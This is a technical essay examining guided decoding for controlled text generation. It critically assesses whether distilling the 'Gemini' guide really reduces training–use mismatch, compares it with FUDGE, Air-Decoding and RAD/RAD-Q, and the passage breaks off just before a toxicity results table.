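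Distillation adds another gap, because Gemini's student has to match its teacher only on the tokens that the training texts contain. At each position, the loss does not constrain the student's scores for the other 50,256 candidates. Two students could therefore both have a distillation loss of zero even if one gave sensible scores to those candidates and the other gave them all 0.99. These students would steer GPT-2 in completely different ways.

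In practice the student generalises from similar tokens and prefixes, but less well where words combine unusually, as in "The villain was deliciously awful". Very inaccurate scores for absurd tokens may do little damage, since nucleus sampling removes those tokens, but errors are harmful on plausible words that the reviewer did not write.

Distillation doesn't have to work this way, because a teacher can score any token after any prefix with one short GPT-2 pass. A reviewer's label applies only to the review as written. Liu and colleagues' loss doesn't use the teacher's ability to score other continuations.

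### Fitting labels and multiplying probabilities

Cross-entropy on individual prefixes, as in FUDGE, gives the guide a correct training target. But a guide always makes some errors, and errors that add the same amount to the training loss can affect steering very differently.

If a candidate's true score is 0.01 and the guide outputs 0.001, the expected cross-entropy rises by about 0.014. It rises by the same amount if the guide outputs 0.583 when the true score is 0.5. At strength 5, the first error divides its candidate's weight by 100,000, while the second multiplies its candidate's weight by about 2.2. Accuracy is an even worse measure of how well a classifier steers, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 a score falls. Liu and colleagues found that the more accurate of two classifiers steered less well.

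Two choices in Gemini do break the factorisation: a guidance strength other than 1 and a training loss on averaged probabilities.

### What the generator's features can change

Liu and colleagues address the mismatch by using GPT-2's hidden states as the classifier's input. They argue that GPT-2 was probably trained on sentences like those in the task corpus, so using its features is roughly equivalent to pretraining the classifier on general text.

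Using GPT-2's hidden states as the classifier's input could well help with prefix shift. If GPT-2 represents "The potato was delicious" and "The film was delightful" in similar ways, a classifier trained on film reviews may do reasonably well on potatoes. But a hidden state is a fixed function of the prefix, so the classifier is still trained only on the hidden states of film reviews, whatever text GPT-2 was trained on. Steering also requires the classifier to handle text that GPT-2 writes, and GPT-2's own training on reviews doesn't prepare the classifier for that.

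Even perfect features don't correct label shift. If a prefix leads to a positive ending 50% of the time in reviews but 80% of the time when the generator continues it, a classifier trained on the reviews still learns 0.5.

### Exposure bias

Researchers described a version of prefix shift in language models well before anyone trained guides. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) warned in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* that an early mistake can lead a model trained by teacher forcing into a state that never occurred in training, where further mistakes are more likely.

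Their remedy, scheduled sampling, randomly feeds in either the true token or the model's own at each training step, and uses the model's own more often as training goes on. On image captioning, it raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. But feeding in random words instead of the model's own predictions also raised the score, to 29.2, so part of the gain may come from training with noise rather than from reducing exposure bias.

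Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They distinguished it from a second problem, that models are trained on scores for individual words but evaluated on whole texts. Similarly, a guide is trained to minimize a loss but used as a multiplier.

They also found a flaw in scheduled sampling. Suppose the true sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has produced "I took a walk". The training target is still the fifth word of the true sentence, so the model learns to write "walk" twice. A guide can have the same problem if trainers replace part of a review with generated words and keep the original label. The prefix then looks more like the prefixes the guide meets in use, but the label belongs to a different text.

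### How fast errors can grow

The standard worst-case result comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's actions, such as steering a car. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell state it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). If the learner errs with probability ε in situations that the expert would reach, its total cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, where each step costs between 0 and 1. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the excess would be about Tε. The extra factor of T arises because one mistake can raise the cost of every later step.

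The quadratic growth can occur. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen whose formula describes a simple copying task in which each output should repeat the last, so a slip persists until another slip cancels it. With ε at 0.001, the formula gives about 1.2 expected mistakes over 50 steps and 17.7 over 200. If slips did not persist, the figures would be 0.05 and 0.2.

A second theorem in the same paper shows that the excess is at most uTε. Here ε is now the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the excess grows only linearly with T.

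*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar bound for multi-turn dialogue. The bound weights a deviation at turn i by H − i, where H is the number of turns and i starts at zero. In a 50-turn conversation, a deviation in the first turn therefore counts 50 times as much as one in the last. The paper also separates the effect of training on fixed histories from the effect of training with a simulated user who behaves unlike a real one. This resembles the distinction between prefix shift and label shift, since an unrealistic simulator misrepresents what follows a given history.

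### How large is the effect in practice?

These bounds describe the worst case, and two groups have measured the actual effect in language models. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, reasoned that if exposure bias is serious, a model should write much better after a human-written prefix than after one of its own. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue both kinds of prefix, at lengths from 20 to 60 tokens. Automatic quality and diversity scores were less than 1% better after human prefixes, and the gap barely changed with length. For 60-token prefixes, human raters scored the quality of the continuations at 3.61 out of 5 after human text and 3.59 after the model's own. The gap in consistency with the context was larger, at about 3%, but it didn't clearly grow with prefix length either.

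He and colleagues treated one transformer as the source of all text and trained a smaller one on its samples, so that they could compare the smaller model's whole next-token distributions with the true ones. By one standard measure of distance, the smaller model's predictions were 1% to 3% further from the truth on its own prefixes than on true ones. They were 87% to 89% further away on true prefixes with the words shuffled, so the measure can detect a bad prefix. The model's writing also improved as it continued from a shuffled prefix, which they call self-recovery.

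Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion. They gave the smallest GPT-2 20,000 Wikipedia prompts, let it write up to 512 tokens, and compared its predictions along the way with those of a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia, which stood in for the truth. They defined the excess error up to length l as

excess = (R − lε) / lε

where R is the total error on contexts that the model wrote, and ε is the average error per step on human-written contexts. An excess of zero means that errors don't accumulate. They found 39% with plain sampling, 61% when the model always took its most probable token, and 70% with beam search, which keeps several promising texts in play. Total error grew almost quadratically with length.

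"Almost quadratic" describes the shape of the curve, but the measured error is far below the worst case. At 512 tokens, an error of T²ε would mean an excess of 51,100%, whereas the measured excess was 39%. Since the measured excess grew roughly in proportion to length, it would be only about 5% at 60 tokens, where He and colleagues found 1% to 3% with a different measure. Length may therefore explain much of the disagreement, but it doesn't explain all of it, because He and colleagues also tried prefixes of 80 and 100 tokens and saw no upward trend.

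Both studies have weaknesses. He and colleagues acknowledge that a model that ignored its context would pass their test. Arora and colleagues use a fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge strange generated text, and its own predictions may be poor on such text. Their highest figures also come from decoding methods that avoid sampling from the model's distribution, so teacher forcing may not fully explain those figures.

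On balance, the evidence suggests that the effect is small for short sampled texts and moderate for long ones. Researchers working on other kinds of generator still treat it as a problem. For example, *VPG* (Liao, He and colleagues, 2026) tries to stop image and video models from drifting by favouring next steps that fit the generated history. This improved the output, but output quality doesn't directly measure drift.

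### From language models to guides

A guide's scores help to choose each token, which then becomes part of the next prefix the guide has to score. If the guide overrates "young" after "The waiter was", the text gets an odd word and the guide has to score a prefix that may be rarer in its training data. Ross and colleagues describe the same feedback loop, but their numerical bound doesn't apply here because it assumes a learner that picks every action alone.

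The reassuring results of He and colleagues may not carry over either. Their models sampled from their own distributions, which apparently kept the text similar to their training data, whereas strong guidance tends to select text that the guide scores too highly. Self-recovery also helps less here, because a generator can return to fluent prose without returning to the wanted attribute.

Errors can also leave the guide with almost no effect. Suppose it wrongly rates a positive ending as almost certain, scoring every candidate between 0.990 and 0.999. Even at strength 5, the odds between any two candidates then change by less than 5%, so the guide does little to steer the text back toward a positive ending.

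How much this mismatch matters depends on the attribute. In a positive review, praise can follow a stray complaint, so one mistake does little harm. But an insult makes a text toxic whatever follows it, and later words can't fix a missed rhyme. The generator's own probabilities limit the damage to fluency, and short texts give errors less chance to build up.

### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure is the model's loss on contexts that it generated divided by its loss on contexts from the data. *MemDLM* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio for diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill it in over many steps. With standard training, the ratio rose steeply as generation went on. Some of that rise may be harmless because, as in the "walk" problem, the paper computes both losses against the original answer, even when the model's partial answer has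 gone in a different but acceptable direction.

For a guide, the ratio would compare its loss on guided prefixes with its loss on corpus prefixes. A perfect guide has a cross-entropy of 0.69 on prefixes that lead to a positive ending half of the time, and 0.33 on prefixes that do so 90% of the time, so its ratio could be about 2 even though it makes no errors. Arora and colleagues avoid this by defining their loss so that a perfect model scores zero. A ratio near 1 doesn't show that a guide is good either, because a guide that gave every prefix 0.5 would also have a ratio of 1.

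Calibration is easier to interpret. Of all the prefixes that a guide scores at about 0.5, half should go on to have the attribute. For generated prefixes, researchers can check this by sampling rollouts, which are continuations from the unguided generator, and labelling them with a separate classifier. A hundred rollouts from one prefix estimate its true score with a standard error of at most 0.05. Four such checks would tell the two kinds of shift apart:

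| Prefixes from | Endings written by | Extra error compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus | People | (starting point) |
| The corpus | The unguided generator | Label shift |
| The unguided generator | The unguided generator | Prefix shift from human to generated text |
| The guided generator | The unguided generator | Prefix shift that guidance causes |

To cover unseen candidates too, researchers would have to run the same checks after plausible tokens that the decoder didn't choose. Liu and colleagues report classification accuracy on held-out film reviews, where neither kind of shift can show up.

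## Did distillation close the gap in the Gemini experiments?

Distillation raised the share of Gemini's sentiment samples that were both fluent and on target from 32% to 75%. Liu and colleagues attribute Gemini's better steering to a smaller mismatch between training and use. But they didn't measure the mismatch, and their figures fit at least as well with the more ordinary explanation that distillation made the guide's scores less extreme.

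### The experiments

The experiments used GPT-2 Large as the generator throughout. For sentiment control, the guides were trained on IMDB, a set of 50,000 film reviews, and the generator continued 15 opening phrases such as "The chicken" and "The year is 1910." For topic control, the guides were trained on AG News, a set of 120,000 articles on world affairs, sport, business and science, and the 20 opening phrases included "To conclude," and "The key aspect". Each method generated 50 texts per phrase. Only one of the sentiment phrases, "The movie", mentions film, so the tests take the sentiment guide well away from the film reviews it was trained on.

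A classifier based on BERT, a language model that reads a whole text at once, estimated how likely each sample was to have the attribute, and GPT-2 XL computed the sample's perplexity. The excellent rate is the share of samples with an attribute likelihood above 90% and a perplexity below 40.

The judge may rely on the same accidental cues as the guides, because Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same collections that the guides learned from and don't mention keeping the two sets of examples apart. A judge that learned from film reviews also faces the mismatch that the experiment is about when it rates GPT-2's sentences about potatoes.

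Human ratings give some protection against this. Fifteen people rated sentiment samples and 20 rated topic samples, on scales from 1 to 5. On sentiment, Gemini scored 4.16 for matching the attribute, while PPLM and GeDi both scored about 3.7. Its fluency score of 3.50 was well above theirs (2.77 and 2.89) but below the 3.92 for unguided GPT-2 text. On topic, Gemini scored higher than GeDi for both relevance (4.62 against 4.26) and fluency (3.79 against 3.40).

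Human raters agreed that Gemini steers well, but the only Gemini variant they rated was the complete system. All the evidence on what distillation contributes therefore comes from BERT and GPT-2 XL.

### Changing one part at a time

Liu and colleagues compared Gemini with three altered versions. The first removes the slow discriminator and trains the fast one directly on the labels. The second replaces the guide with a gated recurrent network that reads the text itself, without GPT-2 features or distillation. The third keeps Gemini's distilled guide but replaces the attribute-driven sampling rule with ordinary nucleus sampling at a threshold of 0.7.

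| Version | Sentiment: attribute score (%) | Sentiment: perplexity | Sentiment: excellent rate (%) | Topic: attribute score (%) | Topic: perplexity | Topic: excellent rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 98.7 | 18.99 | 75.3 | 99.6 | 16.18 | 97.8 |
| Without distillation | 90.9 | 44.62 | 31.5 | 98.2 | 24.51 | 85.0 |
| Recurrent guide | 96.5 | 38.17 | 34.8 | 96.5 | 26.90 | 81.6 |
| Ordinary nucleus sampling | 75.4 | 18.02 | 22.0 | 99.2 | 12.43 | 95.2 |

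Distillation raised the excellent rate by 44 percentage points on sentiment and by 13 on topic. The size of the sentiment gain depends partly on the perplexity cutoff. Both versions with undistilled guides have an average perplexity close to 40, so many of their texts probably miss the cutoff narrowly, and a cutoff of 60 would probably have shown a smaller gain. Still, distillation more than halved perplexity while raising the attribute score, which is an improvement regardless of the cutoff. Liu and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs, but a gain this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

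Topic control leaves less room for improvement because it is easier than sentiment control. A few words such as "baseball" or "Federal Reserve" are enough to establish a text's topic, whereas sentiment depends more on context and people often express it indirectly.

### The argument for a smaller mismatch

Gemini gets better results than the recurrent guide. Liu and colleagues consider whether this is because it has a smaller mismatch or because its guide is a better classifier. They test both guides on held-out IMDB reviews. Gemini's classifies 89.2% correctly and the recurrent one 88.4%. They conclude that the improvement came from reducing the mismatch, since the two guides are about equally accurate.

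This would follow only if accuracy captured everything relevant about a guide apart from the mismatch, and the paper's own results show that it doesn't. The fast discriminator trained without distillation classified 92.8% of the reviews correctly, the best of any guide tested, yet it steered much worse than Gemini. Liu and colleagues conclude that a more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily give better control. Two guides with equal accuracy can therefore still differ greatly in how well they steer, for reasons unrelated to the mismatch.

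The accuracy test also used reviews that people had written, so it can't show how either guide performs on GPT-2's text.

Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, ran the kind of check missing here. They fine-tuned BERT to detect toxicity in comments from a news platform, then tested it on human-labeled text that GPT-3 generated from two sets of prompts. The first set contained sentences from the web, and the second came from a template about someone in a given profession making a controversial or hateful statement. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.54 on the first set and 0.16 on the second. Its calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.31.

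The classifier was the same in both cases, so a single accuracy figure on held-out comments couldn't have predicted such different results. Some of the drop in F1 may reflect different proportions of toxic text in the two sets. Zheng and colleagues classified finished texts for toxicity, so their results don't measure the errors Gemini's guide makes on prefixes. But they do show that errors on generated text can be large and depend heavily on the prompt.

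Automatic judges can have the same problem. Zheng and colleagues compared the human labels with those from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.36 for the web prompts and only 0.15 for the template. This makes it riskier to rely on BERT alone to measure the effect of distillation in Gemini.

### Did the features help?

Gemini proposes to fix the mismatch by giving the guide GPT-2's features. The recurrent guide lacks those features and was not distilled, so comparing it with Gemini can't isolate the effect of the features. Comparing it with the undistilled fast discriminator is cleaner, because that discriminator has the features but also learned directly from labels with the same averaged loss.

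On sentiment, the guide with the features did worse than the guide without them on all three main measures, with an attribute score of 90.9% against 96.5%, a perplexity of 44.62 against 38.17, and an excellent rate of 31.5% against 34.8%. On topic it did slightly better, with an excellent rate of 85.0% against 81.6%. Chance could explain much of the differences in excellent rate, but neither task shows a large benefit from the features. Nearly all of Gemini's advantage over the recurrent guide appears only once distillation is added.

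Distillation might still provide the benefit of GPT-2's richer features. These features come from after the candidate token and reach the fast discriminator only through the slow one, so the undistilled guide never receives them.

That could be true, but the experiments can't confirm it. Liu and colleagues didn't steer with the slow discriminator itself, which would have shown how good those richer features are. They also didn't distil its scores into a recurrent guide. If such a guide performed as well as Gemini, the student's access to GPT-2's features would hardly matter. There would be much stronger evidence for the value of those features if distillation improved the recurrent guide only a little.

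The paper contains one measurement of how far the generated texts were from the training texts. Liu and colleagues trained another BERT classifier to tell GPT-2's samples from film reviews, and report the average probability it gave to each method's output being a review. Gemini's sentiment samples averaged 10.4%, the recurrent guide's 6.0%, and the undistilled guide's 4.3%. Samples from a GPT-2 fine-tuned on the reviews averaged 56.8%.

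Liu and colleagues treat a low score here as good, since a system that controls sentiment shouldn't turn everything into a film review. But the scores also mean that all three guides worked on text that a classifier could easily distinguish from their training data. Nobody measured whether Gemini's guide handled this unfamiliar text better than the other two did.

### Less extreme scores

The scores that each guide gives after each word of a sentence are a better clue to what distillation changed. Liu and colleagues print these scores for "The food is awful but the service is nice". Each score is the guide's probability that the text up to and including that word has positive sentiment.

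| Word | Recurrent guide | Without distillation | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| food | 0.614 | 0.297 | 0.538 |
| is | 0.599 | 0.967 | 0.556 |
| awful | 0.047 | 0.000 | 0.171 |
| but | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.371 |
| the | 0.005 | 0.744 | 0.480 |
| service | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.456 |
| is | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.353 |
| nice | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.581 |

The recurrent guide's score falls at "awful" and stays low. The undistilled guide behaves much more strangely, jumping from below 0.0005 to 0.744 on the word "the" and dropping back on "service", although neither word expresses any sentiment. Gemini's scores fall at "awful", partly recover at "but", and end slightly above one half, which seems sensible for a sentence with mixed sentiment.

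A guidance strength of 5 greatly magnifies these differences. Gemini's guide lowers the odds of choosing "service" over a hypothetical word that would have left the score unchanged by a factor of (0.480/0.456)⁵, or about 1.3. Under the undistilled guide, the factor is at least (0.744/0.0005)⁵, which is more than 10¹⁵, so a harmless word becomes practically impossible to choose. When this happens to enough ordinary words, the generator is left with odd ones, and perplexity rises.

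Extreme scores can also cause problems when they are high. For "The Italian athlete attended the World War in 1940", the recurrent guide's probability of a sports topic reaches 0.964 at "athlete" and stays above that to the end. Gemini's probability falls from 0.798 at "World" to 0.595 at "War" and 0.240 at "1940". When the recurrent guide scores every continuation that high, it has little power to steer the text back to sport.

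The undistilled guide classifies whole reviews well but scores single words badly, probably partly because of its training loss. That loss compares the label with the *average* probability over a whole review, so large errors on individual words can cancel out and still leave the review correctly classified. Steering, however, uses each word's score. The distillation loss compares the fast discriminator with the slow one at each position, which gives the fast one a separate target for each word.

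The slow and fast discriminators share their final row of weights, W₀, which may also make Gemini's scores more moderate. Halving W₀ would halve both logits and cut the squared difference between them to a quarter. The distillation loss therefore favours smaller logits, and so probabilities further from 0 and 1, whenever the fast discriminator can't match the slow one exactly. The label loss favours larger logits, and training reaches a compromise between the two. This effect doesn't depend on who wrote the text, so it could improve steering without reducing the mismatch between training and use.

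Two sentences are weak evidence, and Liu and colleagues chose them as illustrations. Nobody sampled GPT-2's continuations to find the correct probabilities. But other work shows that moderating a guide's scores can have the right kind of effect.

*Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies why strong guidance ruins fluency, using the same opening phrases as Gemini and guides trained on the same collection of film reviews. It traces the problem to a large imbalance between words that express the attribute and all other words. Its guide compares two versions of GPT-2, one tuned towards positive text and one towards negative. In the paper's example, the next word after "The painting" could be "good" or "of". The positive version gives these words probabilities of 0.1 and 0.03, and the negative version gives them 0.01 and 0.05. The guide therefore scores "good" at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01)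 = 0.909 and "of" at 0.03/(0.03 + 0.05) = 0.375, so strong guidance favours "The painting good" over "The painting of".

To fix this, they replace each probability p with −1/ln p before computing the scores. This keeps the order of the words in each version's list but compresses the differences. "Good" now scores 0.667 and "of" scores 0.46. At strength 5, the advantage the guide gives "good" shrinks from a factor of about 84 to about 6.

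The change greatly improved fluency. Perplexity had climbed as guidance became stronger, but the change kept it within a stable range while accuracy remained high. The full method reached 96.8% accuracy on sentiment at a perplexity of 26.7 with GPT-2 Medium as the generator, compared with 94.2% and 169.9 for GeDi. Human raters scored its fluency at 3.96 out of 5, compared with 2.60 for GeDi.

Zhong and colleagues also looked at the 200 tokens ranked highest after guidance. At high strength, about 10% of these were also among the top 200 for both GPT-2 and the guide, compared with 1% without the change. Moderate scores thus leave more words that are both natural and suitable.

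*Air-Decoding* uses no distillation and doesn't address the difference between human and generated text, yet it shows that moderating a guide's scores can be enough to restore fluency. This doesn't prove that Gemini works for the same reason, and Zhong and colleagues say they haven't investigated the fundamental cause of their own result. But Gemini's behavior is suggestively similar, in that its attribute score rose while perplexity on sentiment hardly changed when Liu and colleagues increased its guidance strength. They don't report the same test for the undistilled guide.

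Liu and colleagues also report the comparison between versions of Gemini only at strength 5. An overconfident guide may need a lower setting, so the undistilled versions might have done better with separate tuning. *ECO Decoding* (2025) adjusts the strength at each step, based on how uncertain the generator and the attribute classifier are, because a fixed strength can damage fluency and grammar. Tuning would probably help the recurrent guide more than the undistilled Gemini guide. Weaker guidance makes overconfidence less harmful, but it would not correct the unjustified ranking of "service" far below "the".

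The two explanations can overlap, since classifiers are often overconfident on unfamiliar text. If the undistilled guide gives sensible scores on film reviews and extreme ones only on GPT-2's writing, then the mismatch causes the extreme scores. If its scores are just as extreme on held-out reviews, the mismatch isn't needed to explain them. Liu and colleagues could have checked this, but they report only accuracy.

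### The decoding rule

Gemini's results also depend heavily on its attribute-driven nucleus sampling. Replacing it with ordinary nucleus sampling lowered the excellent rate for sentiment from 75.3% to 22.0%, an even larger drop than removing distillation caused. Perplexity barely changed, so almost all of the loss was in control over sentiment.

Without the rule, the distilled guide did no better than a simple baseline. Liu and colleagues had GPT-2 write three unguided samples and kept the one that a BERT classifier preferred. This baseline had an attribute score of 75.7%, a perplexity of 11.57 and an excellent rate of 24.4%, compared with 75.4%, 18.02 and 22.0% for Gemini with ordinary sampling. The paper doesn't say whether the classifier that chose the samples also judged the results, so the baseline may have had an unfair advantage. Even so, this is a weak result for a guide at strength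 5.

The rule helps other guides too. Liu and colleagues added it to their own implementation of FUDGE, and the sentiment results allow a rough comparison of excellent rates:

| Guide | Ordinary sampling | Attribute-driven rule |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 18.1% | 35.2% |
| Gemini | 22.0% | 75.3% |

Under ordinary sampling, the two guides perform similarly, and most of Gemini's advantage appears only when the rule is added. This makes sense if distillation mainly improved the individual scores. The rule keeps only the tokens that the guide ranks highest, so it amplifies the effect of the guide's ranking, whether good or bad.

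FUDGE with the rule also performs much like the recurrent version of Gemini, which uses the same rule. FUDGE has an attribute score of 93.6%, a perplexity of 32.83 and an excellent rate of 35.2%, compared with 96.5%, 38.17 and 34.8% for Gemini. This similarity is reassuring because both guides are recurrent, lack GPT-2's features and classify reviews about equally well. It also means that much of the published gap between Gemini and FUDGE comes from decoding rather than from how either guide was trained.

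The comparison under ordinary sampling is not entirely fair, because FUDGE drew each token from the ten most probable, following the original method, while Gemini used nucleus sampling. Yang and Klein also didn't raise their guide's score to a power, and Liu and colleagues don't make clear whether they did so for FUDGE. FUDGE's sentiment samples had a perplexity of 11.06, close to the unguided baseline's 11.57, as one would expect from weak guidance.

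On topic control, the rule raised Gemini's excellent rate only slightly, from 95.2% to 97.8%, and perplexity worsened from 12.43 to 16.18. Even under ordinary sampling, Gemini's guide appears to beat FUDGE's, by 95.2% to 77.8%. This would be good evidence that the guide itself is better, if the figures were reliable.

The topic results seem to contain a mistake. FUDGE with the attribute-driven rule has the same results as Gemini without it on six of the seven measures: perplexity, excellent rate, all three diversity scores and resemblance to the news articles. The attribute scores differ, at 96.9% and 99.2%. Two different guides with different decoding rules are unlikely to agree this closely by chance. One row is probably a copying error, and the paper gives no way to tell which, so the excellent rate of 95.2% is doubtful in both rows.

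Some perplexities also recur in another experiment, in which Liu and colleagues controlled sentiment and topic together by multiplying the scores of two guides. The fine-tuned baseline again has a perplexity of 12.43, and Gemini has 18.99, as in the sentiment experiment, although the opening phrases and the task are different. Either repetition could be a coincidence, but these numbers deserve less trust than the rest. The sentiment results for the altered versions have no such repetition.

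In the combined experiment, Gemini produced both the wanted sentiment and the wanted topic in 83.5% of samples, against 28.2% for the baseline, which combined two sets of learned vectors in GPT-2's input. The baseline often drifted into film reviews even when the topic was sport or business. Gemini's sentiment score fell from 98.7% to 83.9%, perhaps because a guide trained on film reviews was scoring news-like text. But the two guides may also have conflicted, and the judge had learned sentiment from film reviews too.

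### The loss of diversity

Gemini's stronger control came with more repetitive writing. On topic control, it had the lowest diversity of any method tested, with a Dist-1 of 0.27 and a Dist-2 of 0.64, compared with 0.38 and 0.79 for FUDGE. On sentiment, its Dist-1 of 0.31 was also the lowest, though PPLM's pairs and triples of words were less diverse. One of Gemini's positive sports samples includes "The best football player in the world is the greatest football player of".

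Liu and colleagues blame the attribute-driven rule for the repetition, and their figures partly support this. With ordinary sampling instead, Gemini's Dist-1 on sentiment rose from 0.31 to 0.43. But the same rule didn't make the other guides repetitive. FUDGE's Dist-1 on sentiment rose from 0.39 to 0.44 when the rule was added, and the undistilled Gemini guide reached 0.45 with the rule in place.

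So the repetition seems to come from combining the rule with a distilled guide. Perhaps Gemini's smoother scores keep ranking the same few words of praise highest, while the undistilled guide's erratic scores favour different words each time. That variety isn't worth much, since it comes with a perplexity of 44.62. But the repetition may make Gemini look better than it is, since repetitive text tends to have low perplexity and the excellent rate doesn't penalise it. Part of the fall in perplexity that accompanies distillation could therefore be a loss of variety, although Gemini's human fluency ratings suggest that this isn't the only cause.

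### Later tests

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments. The survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) lists Gemini among methods that solve special problems in guided decoding. It restates the original claim that Gemini deals with inconsistent features between training and inference, but does not test it.

A broader retest gives reason for caution about Gemini's published scores. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) ran 12 systems, including PPLM, GeDi and DExperts, on the same datasets with the same measures. Most of the results differed substantially from the original reports and were usually worse. Lorandi and Belz also warn that different classifiers can rank the same systems differently, so they average the results from three. Gemini wasn't among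 the 12 systems, and its published scores depend on one BERT classifier for each task.

The results are also from 2022, and all of them use GPT-2 Large as the generator. Much larger models have different hidden states and write more fluently without guidance, so the benefit of distillation could be larger or smaller for them, and the Gemini experiments don't show which.

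## What have later distilled guides shown?

Two later lines of work fill some of the gaps that the Gemini experiments left. One distils a slow guide into a fast one and steers with each, so teacher and student can be compared directly. The other distils the generator into a much simpler model, then uses that model to calculate how a text is likely to turn out.

### RAD, the slow teacher

The teacher in the first line of work is RAD, the guide by Deng and Raffel that runs a GPT-2 Small separately on each candidate. Like FUDGE, it learns from every prefix of a labelled text, but it minimises a squared error. For a text of l tokens with a label y between 0 and 1,

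loss = Σ t · (r_t − y)² / (1 + 2 + … + l)

where r_t is the guide's score after t tokens. Later prefixes count for more. In a comment of 20 tokens, the whole comment has a weight of 20/210 and the first token alone has 1/210.

The best score for a prefix under this loss is a weighted average of the labels of the texts that begin with it, with weights that depend on each text's length. An opening word has a weight of 1/55 in a 10-token comment and 1/5,050 in a 100-token one, so the short comment counts about 92 times as much. If short comments are more often toxic than long ones, the scores of early prefixes will be wrong even with unlimited data.

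During generation, RAD adds β times a candidate's score to its logit, which multiplies its probability by e^(β · score). The steering depends on the difference between two candidates' scores, whereas FUDGE's depends on their ratio. At β = 100, scoring 0.05 higher than another candidate multiplies the odds of being chosen over it by e⁵, or about 148. Deng and Raffel trained the toxicity version on two million human-rated comments, and it produced less toxic text than any other method they compared, including several that retrain the generator.

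### One pass for every candidate

*On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, by Sergey Troshin, Vlad Niculae and Antske Fokkens, calls this guide RAD-V and distils it into a faster one called RAD-Q. The letters come from reinforcement learning, where V is the value of a situation and Q is the value of an action in a situation. Instead of running on every candidate, RAD-Q runs once on the prefix to get a vector h, then combines h with a fixed vector e_v for each token v in the vocabulary:

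score(v | prefix) = h · w + h · (W e_v)

The vector w and the matrix W are learned for the attribute. The first term is the prefix's score, which serves as a baseline, and the second is the change v would make to that score. The baseline is the same for all candidates, so it cancels in the softmax and has no effect on steering. During training, it accounts for what the candidates have in common, so W only has to capture the differences between them.

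This design limits what RAD-Q can express. The right scores form a table, which Troshin and colleagues call the reward matrix, with a row for every prefix and a column for every token. With GPT-2 Small as the guide, h has 768 entries, so every row that RAD-Q can produce is a weighted sum of the same 768 basic rows, and its table has a rank of at most 768. RAD-V computes each cell in a separate pass and has no such limit.

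Some simple rules need a higher rank. Suppose a guide must allow certain full names (score 1) and block others (score 0), and that the remaining combinations never occur in training:

| Prefix ends with | Adams | Baker | Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | ? | ? |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | ? |
| Cara | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table is triangular with ones on its diagonal, so its determinant is 1 whatever numbers replace the question marks. No row is therefore a mixture of the other two, and the table has rank 3. A guide whose h had only two entries could not reproduce it. The same argument works for any number of names.

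Troshin and colleagues tried it with 1,024 first names and 1,024 last names. RAD-V fitted the known cells with a mean squared error below 0.000005, while RAD-Q's error stayed above 0.0001. Only 1,024 of the roughly 525,000 known cells contain a 1, so a guide could block about 50 of the allowed names outright and still have a mean squared error of only about 0.0001.

Toxicity and sentiment seem easier. For both training sets, a table of rank 767 matches the known cells with a mean squared error below 0.000001. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most long prefixes occur only once. Their rows have a single known cell, which a table can fit perfectly by copying its value across the row. A guide that did this everywhere would give all candidates the same score, so it would never steer.

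In a second, more informative measurement, Troshin and colleagues used the trained RAD-V to score every token in the vocabulary after each of a sample of prefixes. The resulting table also had a rank below 768, so on these tasks the slow guide did not produce the higher-rank tables it is capable of. They note that some kinds of toxicity might still require a higher rank.

### A default for unseen candidates

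The RAD-V teacher is finished and frozen before distillation starts, unlike Gemini's. At each position in a training text, the student minimises

(student's score − teacher's score)²

for the token that actually comes next. Like Gemini's loss, this ignores the tokens that could have come next but didn't. Troshin and colleagues therefore add a penalty. At each position they draw one token u at random from the whole vocabulary and penalise the square of its change term:

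penalty = (h · W e_u)²

This trains the guide to keep a token's score at the baseline unless the training texts support a different score. If every candidate token stays at the baseline, the guide leaves the generator's probabilities unchanged.

The penalty partly addresses the problem of unobserved candidates by pulling their scores towards a neutral default. But it applies the same pull to a randomly drawn insult as to a randomly drawn preposition, although the teacher could have scored both.

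The penalty also rarely applies to the tokens the decoder is choosing between. If the decoder considers 20 candidates, a random draw from 50,257 tokens selects one of them about once in 2,500 positions. Most of the penalty's effect on plausible candidates must come indirectly, through the matrix W that all tokens share. That effect seems modest, since the distilled guide reduced toxicity by about as much without the penalty, and the text was slightly less fluent.

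### Does the student match its teacher?

For toxicity, Troshin and colleagues used 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web, and generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. Perspective API scored the continuations. The main measure is the score of the most toxic of the 25, averaged over all prompts. They compared three guides: the RAD-V teacher, a RAD-Q distilled from it, and a RAD-Q trained directly on the labels. These are the results with GPT-2 Large as the generator and 20 candidates per step:

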